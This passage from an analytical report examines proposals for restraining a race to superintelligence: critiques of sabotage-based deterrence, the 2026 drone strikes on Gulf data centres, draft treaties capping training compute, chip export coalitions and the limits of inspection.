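Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that MAIM's critical weakness is that rivals cannot stop a project they have not noticed. An American agency might miss a new Chinese training method and let China win. Or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and Washington might then sabotage a harmless project.

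Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips and data centres are imperfect guides to progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials, and its developers attributed its success partly to better algorithms.
- Progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to report and governments to act on.
- At least a dozen American laboratories build frontier models, some at several sites, and more work in Europe.
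- Spying can itself cause a crisis, because an agent who watches a laboratory to judge its progress can also steal its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that abandoning the theory would not remove the danger, but a threat that depends on good information works worst in these conditions. They also argue that the threat will help rivals see more of each other's AI projects, because a state that fears being sabotaged by mistake has a reason to accept inspections. The original paper suggests that AI inspectors could eventually check a data centre and report only whether it was building a forbidden model, without revealing trade secrets. Arnold objects that such tools do not yet exist and may not arrive in time.

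*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes the middle view that a regime of threatened sabotage is stable only if each side can see and disrupt enough of the other's AI work, and that governments can improve both abilities. Governments can try, but each also has a reason to hide its own work, and Arnold expects disinformation that understates progress.

### Where the line lies

Even with good information, a government has to decide what would justify sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a rival can use the salami tactics described earlier to develop AI.

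Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a line, the intelligence recursion, and that a line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has tested the threat by bringing down the American power grid. But it would be clear at once that an attack had brought down the grid. Laboratories already use AI to help with research and can automate the rest gradually, so two governments might honestly disagree about whether a recursion had begun.

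David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, which would leave too little time for it to serve as a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years. That reply works only if the recursion is slow, but they add that inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. An earlier line would cover more ordinary research, so governments would find it harder to agree on.

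### Projects that survive an attack

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project. A developer can rebuild a data centre, move training elsewhere or spread the work over many sites, and a government with enough money might put some of the work underground. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that frontier training still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings, that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and that protecting everything would greatly slow a state down.

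Hendrycks and colleagues' case is strongest for the largest training projects and weakens as smaller or scattered sites become sufficient for frontier development. They anticipate this and want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Under such an agreement, a government would have to leave its most valuable industry open to attack by its main rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert interference, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, losing cheaper and less provocative options.

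### Whether sabotage would start a war

Wildeford and Delaney regard escalation as the biggest problem for MAIM's credibility. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and American leaders, knowing this, might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. Training a large model is also a normal, legal activity, unlike firing a missile at a data centre.

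Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence, whereas Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Allies and courts would care which description applied, but the decision to sabotage would depend more on the stakes.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival's superintelligence would do a state 20 units of harm and that sabotage works 70 per cent of the time. Sabotage then prevents 14 units of expected harm. If it also carries a 10 per cent chance of a war that would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm from war is 10 units, and the state should act. But if its leaders think there is only a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence would bring dominance, sabotage prevents only 7 units of expected harm, and they should not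 act. The credibility of the threat therefore depends on how sure they are that a rival's lead would be a disaster.

The closest recent precedent is discouraging. Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which included air strikes in June 2025. The strikes did not settle the dispute, and by the following March the United States and Israel were fighting a much larger war with Iran, though that war also had other causes. Unlike China or Russia, Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter them.

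### Whether a lead in AI threatens a vital interest

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could also add decoys and choose its movements at random and in secret, so an AI could not predict them.

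A perfect missile defence faces similar obstacles. An enemy could send hypersonic missiles on unpredictable paths, or smuggle small bombs into the country the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon notes that worries about American missile defence already appear to have contributed to Russia's work on a nuclear-powered torpedo, which no missile defence could stop.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can prevail even if it is weaker. A state with superintelligence could become much richer and better at conventional war but still be unable to conquer or freely coerce a nuclear-armed rival. If so, fear of a rival's lead does not justify the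 danger of attacking its data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any one weapon than about how fast a state with superintelligence could invent new ones. Fearon replies that a debate in which superintelligence can do anything imaginable cannot guide policy, and this is persuasive for the particular nuclear problems he examines. His argument is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. It also does not cover the other half of the case for MAIM, the danger that a state loses control of its AI, because a nuclear arsenal would not deter an AI that nobody controlled. Fearon says he has no considered view on that danger.

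Even if Fearon is right, leaders may also attack because of what they believe. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, thinks beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what AI can actually do. Moscow's alarm at ten interceptors in Poland was likewise based more on belief than on what the interceptors could do.

Fearon's argument implies that a state seeking to restrain a rival's AI development will find it harder to make credible threats and easier to strike a deal. Leaders who doubt that AI will decide everything have less reason to risk a war by sabotaging a rival. They also have less reason to think that no concession could be worth accepting limits on their own frontier AI.

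### How a threatened state could respond

Mueller sorts the ways a state could avert attacks on its AI projects into three groups. The state can protect the projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival and reward it for not attacking.

A state can protect its AI project with active defences, concealment, stronger buildings and spare capacity elsewhere. It pays for most of this in advance, and an attacker can pick whichever weak point remains. Protection also lowers p in the illustration above, so a state that protects its project well is freer to race.

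Threatening to retaliate against sabotage costs less than defending against it, as long as no one tests the threat. The threat is believable against a large missile attack, but much less so against a small attack or a deniable one, where the victim may not know whom to punish. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI projects may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its weaker programme to ruin the stronger one.

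A state can reassure a rival by opening its projects to view, sharing technology or deliberately leaving its data centres vulnerable. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. He doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable, because private companies own most of its AI infrastructure and much of it is redundant. He also warns that a state cannot maximise both protection and reassurance, since the defences that keep out saboteurs also hide what happens inside.

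Mueller has since moved further towards protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry able to survive an attack, without slowing its progress, so that nobody has much to gain from attacking it. This should discourage sabotage, but it also makes it harder for China to stop an American bid for dominance. Under MAIM, that would be a reason for China to act before the protection was complete.

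Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. But assurances about superintelligence are unusually hard to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that tries to signal that it would not use a decisive advantage against its rival's sovereignty. Before the leader gains that advantage, the rival must decide whether to attack, without knowing whether the signal is honest. The rival would learn nothing from a signal that a state with bad intentions could send just as easily. To be believed, the leader would have to accept a measure that a state planning to dominate its rivals would refuse, such as intrusive inspection.

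### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

In March 2026, drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby strike caused structural damage to one in Bahrain. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* reported that the Emirati stock market closed for two days and that the disruption affected flights in Dubai and Kuwait. The United States and Israel struck data centres in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*.

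Iran published a list of 29 technology sites that it planned to attack, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sites. On 21 July it hit the Amazon site in Bahrain again because, it said, Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that the two sides had attacked at least five data centres by early August.

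Iran's drone strikes on Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain support the claim that large data centres are easy to disrupt. More than six months after the first strikes, the damaged sites were still mostly offline, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Drones are also far cheaper than hypersonic missiles.

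The war provides much less evidence about whether MAIM would deter anyone. Iran wanted to hurt the American military and the Gulf economies, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop a frontier model. Mueller had expected that AI sites might be attacked in wars over other issues, such as Taiwan. Iran was also already at war with the United States, whereas a Chinese or American leader who sabotaged a rival's project in peacetime would risk starting a war.

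The attacks also showed that the same data centres can serve both AI and everyday services. Hendrycks and colleagues want large AI data centres far from cities so that an attack would not endanger civilians, but distance would not protect a bank whose records were inside. Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions. That kind of redundancy keeps services running after an attack, and it could also help a determined AI developer keep working.

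The war made American chips a security risk for the countries that host data centres. Goldman writes that the Gulf states have pledged more than 2 trillion dollars of AI-related investment with the United States, on condition that they also give up equivalent Chinese technology, and that this alignment exposed their data centres to Iranian attack. Insurers now charge more or refuse cover. OpenAI, which was to be the first tenant of the planned Abu Dhabi campus, had not signed a lease by September, although the Hindustan Times report does not establish that the attacks were the reason.

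If Iran hoped to separate the Emirates from the United States, it failed. The Emirates joined the war and won easier access to American chips. An outside power can make hosting AI more expensive by threatening the host, but the host may respond by moving closer to its protector.

### Making a patron restrain its ally

So far the threat has concerned a state's own project. Hendrycks and colleagues write that any state's bid for dominance would be sabotaged and that any rival might carry out the sabotage, so smaller countries are not exempt. They do not explain how the threat would make a state such as China restrain an ally. For rogue states and terrorists, who may not respond to threats, they rely on keeping chips and dangerous models out of reach.

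In the simplest version, Washington would tell Beijing that it will sabotage the ally's project unless Beijing stops it first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the project would do the United States 8 units of harm, that sabotage works 70 per cent of the time, and that the risk of a wider conflict counts as 3 units of harm. Sabotage then has an expected net benefit of 2.6 units, so the threat is credible. Suppose also that an attack on its ally would do China 4 units of harm, through damaged equipment and lost standing as a protector, and that pressuring the ally would do it 2. If pressure always worked, China should apply it whenever it thinks the chance of an attack is above one-half. If pressure worked only half the time, it would spare China at most 2 units of expected harm, no more than it causes, so China would have no reason to apply it even if an attack were certain.

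China could also protect its ally by announcing that it would treat an attack on the ally's data centres as an attack on itself. If Washington believed this, the risk of conflict might rise from 3 to 10. Sabotage would no longer be worthwhile, so the threat would no longer be credible. Kennedy gave Khrushchev a similar choice over the Chinese bomb in 1963, and Khrushchev accepted neither option.

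Washington could instead threaten China's own AI projects, or something unrelated to AI, if China's ally continued. Threatening something unrelated would be issue linkage in the full sense, and the top of the MAIM ladder already includes threats to non-AI assets. But sabotaging a Chinese laboratory would risk war with a nuclear power and leave the ally's project running, so Washington would face most of the drawbacks of sabotaging that project directly without stopping it. Beijing could recognize this and doubt the threat, as it could with the threat to help Japan build a bomb. A threat against trade would be safer and easier to believe, though it would no longer depend on MAIM.

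The threat is most likely to work when the patron also fears the project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even allies would be gravely concerned if a state began an intelligence recursion, because a loss of control over the AI would threaten them too. Washington would then not need a large concession or threat to act, much as Moscow and Washington both wanted to stop South Africa's planned nuclear test in 1977. The asking state would mainly need to show Washington what its ally was doing, in time for Washington to cut off the ally's chips, computing power or engineers.

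Two powers that shared this fear could also threaten third countries together. The MAIM paper mentions a joint "off-switch" as one way to make the regime more stable. If both powers had promised to use it, a small state would struggle to play them off against each other. Each power would have to let the other judge when its own ally had gone too far, and keep the promise even when that ally was useful elsewhere. The United States did not do this with Pakistan in the 1980s, when it continued to send aid despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons program because it needed help against the Soviets in Afghanistan.

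## Proposed treaties and coalitions that would restrain non-members

Two powers that feared the same AI project could promise in advance to act against it together, wherever it was. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty built on that promise. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Their treaty would halt frontier development, possibly for decades, and would use access to chips, then sanctions, and finally force to make other countries comply.

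### The ban and its limits

The draft's first article bars members from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their territory do so. The draft defines it as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that, so the working limits apply to things they can count. The draft treats any unauthorised work beyond those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

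Members would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The developer would have to show them all its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using older models but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

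The draft would also give members 120 days to place every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a declared and monitored site. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres has a much higher threshold, about 750 H100s.

The draft's most unusual limit is a ban on research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, though it allows work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. A limit on chips alone would not work for long, because better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls each year to about a third of the previous year's level.

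### What members get and who enforces it

An executive council would run the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China. It could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that carries out inspections. Other governments would join on these terms:

| | Members | States that stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **AI chips** | can buy and own them, under monitoring | members normally refuse to sell |
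| **Chip-making machines** | can buy them if the whole council agrees | members normally refuse to sell |
| **Other advanced chips** | free trade with other members | purchases need the technical body's authorisation |
| **Rented computing** | available, under monitoring | available at first, under monitoring, but members could end it |
| **Suspected superintelligence project** | inspections, loss of chips, sanctions, then force | sanctions and visa bans, then force |

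The reward for joining is the right to keep using today's AI. This is a good bargain for a country with no frontier laboratory and no plans to start one, because it gives up little. The United States and China would give up much more, and the draft offers them nothing on trade, Taiwan or any other issue. Each would gain only the other's restraint and its help in restraining everyone else. The linkage is therefore aimed at third countries, and the two founders would have to want the halt for its own sake. Scher and colleagues accept that neither country wanted this in mid-2025.

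Each member would enforce the treaty in its own territory, but the refusal to sell chips would depend mostly on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands and the two or three companies that make most of the memory AI chips need. Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty that China helps to run, so the draft would copy Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

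The first article contains the clause that matters most for an ally's programme. Each member "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" against development in non-member states. The superpowers made a similar informal promise when they enforced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each agreeing not to protect states that the other was pressuring. Under this clause, China would not have to help the United States put pressure on a non-member ally, but it could not shield the ally's data centres from that pressure. It might still dispute which measures were "reasonable".

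A member would have to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the whole council had approved the inspection, so China or the United States could block inspections of its own sites or an ally's. Beyond inspections, a government could use its own spies and satellites, and finally what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and air strikes. Any member with credible evidence could take these actions alone, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each action afterwards, but if that review also needs consensus, a superpower could veto a finding against itself.

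A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, and could still face attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

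### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would also restrict chip imports, but for a milder purpose. Frontier development would continue, with governments requiring companies to assess the risks before large training runs and to accept audits of their data centres. An International AI Agency would check each country's rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a state whose rules the agency had not certified could not import advanced chips. Governments would first register each chip under a unique identity, then add random audits and on-chip security features.

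The two plans would leave different countries outside. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, then add other countries. Belfield would build on existing American export controls, and also proposes a frontier project run by the United States and its allies, with agreements with adversaries as its last phase. Under Belfield's plan, China would probably be the most important non-member at first. Because China has its own chip industry, the offer of imported chips would be a weaker incentive for it each year.

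A chip agreement that grew out of American controls on China would also have a political disadvantage, because those controls target one country. The older supplier groups, which control nuclear and other military goods, agree on lists that apply to every destination. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that controls aimed at particular states, or serving only strategic interests, could undermine the legitimacy of the whole system.

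Under Belfield's agreement, a country could get chips only by regulating AI properly, so governments would know what they had to do. That would be a clear advantage over current practice, in which the United States has used chips partly to reward the United Arab Emirates for its help against Iran. But the United States would lose a useful way to reward friendly governments, and probably would not give it up willingly.

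### Middle powers acting first

Some proposals rely on *middle powers* to act without waiting for the United States or China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls this term contested, but in writing about AI it usually means leading countries other than those two.

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed the most ambitious plan. A coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. It would move from targeted sanctions to full economic isolation as a country pursued more dangerous research. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for 20 per cent of both world economic output and world population. By rough estimates, the European Union and India together would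 narrowly pass both thresholds. The plan's supporters hope that each superpower would then see an advantage in joining before its rival did.

Countries do depend on each other for chips, as this idea assumes. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that the United States hosts many of the leading chip designers and cloud companies but relies heavily on Asia for fabrication, memory and packaging. It adds that a supplier's power depends on how hard it is to replace as well as on its market share, since buyers need time to test a new supplier's parts and rewrite their software, and new factories take years to build. A country that makes something irreplaceable could therefore do damage quickly by withholding it, though buyers with large stocks could hold out longer.

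That power would affect the two superpowers very unequally. The Netherlands already keeps its EUV machines out of China, so all it could do further is refuse to sell or service older ones. But cutting off TSMC would mainly hurt American laboratories, which have the most to lose from a shortage of the best chips. A coalition that held back one side more would help the other win the race, and Washington would certainly object on those grounds.

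Besides applying its rules on foreign-made equipment, Washington can retaliate by cutting off access to American AI models. Brookings cites a June 2026 case in which the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country whose companies depended on those models would hesitate to start an embargo. Japan and the Netherlands could also lose American military protection.

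In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises Conjecture and ControlAI for admitting in their paper what it would take to stop the superpowers, but thinks the plan could not work because it gives members no way to back down and each of them could gain a great deal by defecting. Leicht also argues that no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Leicht concedes that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal".

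Suppose, using invented figures, that an embargo costs a supplier 5 units and that its participation raises the chance of stopping the race by 5 percentage points. The supplier should join only if it values stopping the race at 100 units or more. If Washington offers it 3 units to stay out, the threshold rises to 160. A government that believes superintelligence might kill everyone could still join, but one that sees AI mainly as an industry it is missing out on would take Washington's offer.

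A simulation offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *GPS-Bench* (2026), language models played 13 governments, companies and other groups affected by the American chip controls of 2022. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese players, and the countries in between sided with the West. Language models largely reproduce what people have already written, so the result may reflect only what commentators expect.

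Other advice to middle powers might give them more bargaining power later, but it would not restrain American or Chinese laboratories now. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, meaning enough control over the technology to use it in the national interest. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests building the factories, robots and chip plants that powerful AI will need, and keeping nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. Leicht wants safety campaigners to help countries protect themselves against misuse and lost income.

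### Why nuclear inspection may not transfer

All the treaty proposals assume that governments can check what others are doing with AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that this assumption fails because civilian and military AI look alike and close inspection exposes secrets, which puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

A warship looks different from a ferry, but software that plans delivery routes can also plan attacks, and the computers look the same. To tell whether a system is military or civilian, an inspector would have to examine its algorithms and training data, and how its owner uses it.

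An AI inspector might learn how a country plans its defence and what its leading companies know, whereas an IAEA inspector at a power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. A government that refuses AI inspection may be cheating or only protecting secrets, and its rival cannot tell which. Both governments then have a reason to keep developing AI in private, even if both would prefer a limit.

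AI may also push other weapons into the dead zone. Uncrewed warships don't need cabins, so a cargo vessel with AI navigation and hidden missiles could pass for an ordinary one. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, fighters quickly turned commercial drones into weapons.

This argument is strong against limits on how governments use AI, but weaker against the superintelligence draft. The draft caps all large training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not need to separate military from civilian work. American and Chinese inspectors would still see secrets, because they would read each other's training code and data. Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from removing storage devices or data and would allow lighter monitoring at sensitive sites, but those are the sites where a rival would most expect cheating.

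The chip industry contradicts Vaynman and Volpe's further claim that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories. Belfield reports that each item controlled by the main nuclear suppliers' group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Vaynman and Volpe make a stronger point when they cite DeepSeek's success despite the American controls. A small group of suppliers can make staying outside a treaty expensive but may be unable to stop a determined outsider.

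### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI instead of limiting AI itself. A cartel of leading states and companies would require military systems to have features not required of civilian ones, such as cryptographic watermarks, separate hardware, isolated networks or decisions that a person can trace. Rivals could then see roughly what the others were building, and could negotiate limits on any weapons that became too dangerous or expensive.

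One proposed precedent comes from rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos, so that they could survive an attack, and kept the space launchers above ground, where they could carry heavier loads. Neither government did this for arms control, but it let outsiders tell the two apart.

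The cartel would spread its rules by requiring countries that wanted military AI or security guarantees from a member to adopt the same markings. The Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly withheld sensitive technology from India until it granted the country an exemption in 2008. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could run such a scheme alone, or even with China, because other governments and private companies matter too much.

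Some companies would join in the hope of charging more, as sellers of certified timber do when large retailers insist on the certificate. Others would join for fear of exclusion, as American chemical companies stood to lose up to $600 million a year if left outside the treaty banning chemical weapons. Governments can also enforce the rules, as the customs services of 86 countries do for the scheme that keeps conflict diamonds out of trade. AI companies want military contracts, and marking only their military products might cost them fairly little.

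The cartel would work only if a member that cheats could not hide a lead for long or gain much from it, and if the rules did not expose companies' secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore assume that no state can win a decisive advantage by reaching highly capable AI first, which is nearly the opposite of what Scher and colleagues fear. The cartel would also not restrict frontier development. It would give a government a clearer view of a rival's weapons, but it would not slow the rival's laboratories or restrain the models behind those weapons.

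### What inspectors could find

The biggest sites are the easiest to monitor. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s, because of its size and electricity use, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Governments would also have to trace chips sold years ago, including those already smuggled into China.

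The uncertain range is large enough to matter. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about how heavily the chips would be used, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. In a year they could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. GPT-4 is not a superintelligence, so the limit leaves some room for error. But if the research ban failed and methods kept improving threefold a year, after three years the same chips would be equivalent to 27 times as many chips using the original methods.

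Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check some of what the chips do. Training a model currently needs much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could require cables too slow for training. They could also repeat a sample of declared work and compare the results. The IAEA already relies on over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Chips that report their own use would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms that resist covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress by late 2025. Until those mechanisms exist, inspectors would have to stay on site or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

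Checking what a finished model is doing is much harder. The draft treaty assumes that running existing models would not greatly advance AI research, which Scher and colleagues thought reasonable in August 2025. Laboratories have since used AI models for a growing share of their research. A permitted model running on permitted chips could therefore do some of the research that the treaty forbids, and cameras and slow cables would not reveal it.

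Inspectors could also interview technical staff, and members would offer asylum to anyone who reported a violation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. Interviews and asylum might expose a large project, but a few researchers with a new method and ordinary computers could escape notice. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) studied nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements and looked for breaches of each. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons, and outsiders learned its true size largely from defectors.

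Within a few years, better algorithms and smaller chips could make it impossible to set up monitoring, according to an article in the online magazine Persuasion.

### If a major power stays out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted even though France and China stayed out until 1992 and India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining. Each new arsenal made the world more dangerous, but members' restraint was still worthwhile. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could end human life, so their treaty would have to prevent every attempt to build one.

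By one estimate, the United States could pause without China for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stayed outside a wider treaty, members could refuse it chips, but China already makes some of its own. It could also sell chips or rent computing power to other non-members, which would then have less reason to join. Members could threaten force, but attacking Chinese data centres, like other sabotage, would risk war with a nuclear power. An American refusal to join would damage the treaty even more, because the existing chip controls depend on American companies and rules.

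A slowdown might be easier to agree on than a halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for a deal among all the major powers, in which the United States and China would accept a "verified slowdown" that spreads development that might otherwise take a year over perhaps a decade. Both governments could keep their laboratories, and each could speed up again if it caught the other cheating. The two would still have to hold back everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect that even if both superpowers stopped completely, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years unless somebody enforced the agreement worldwide.
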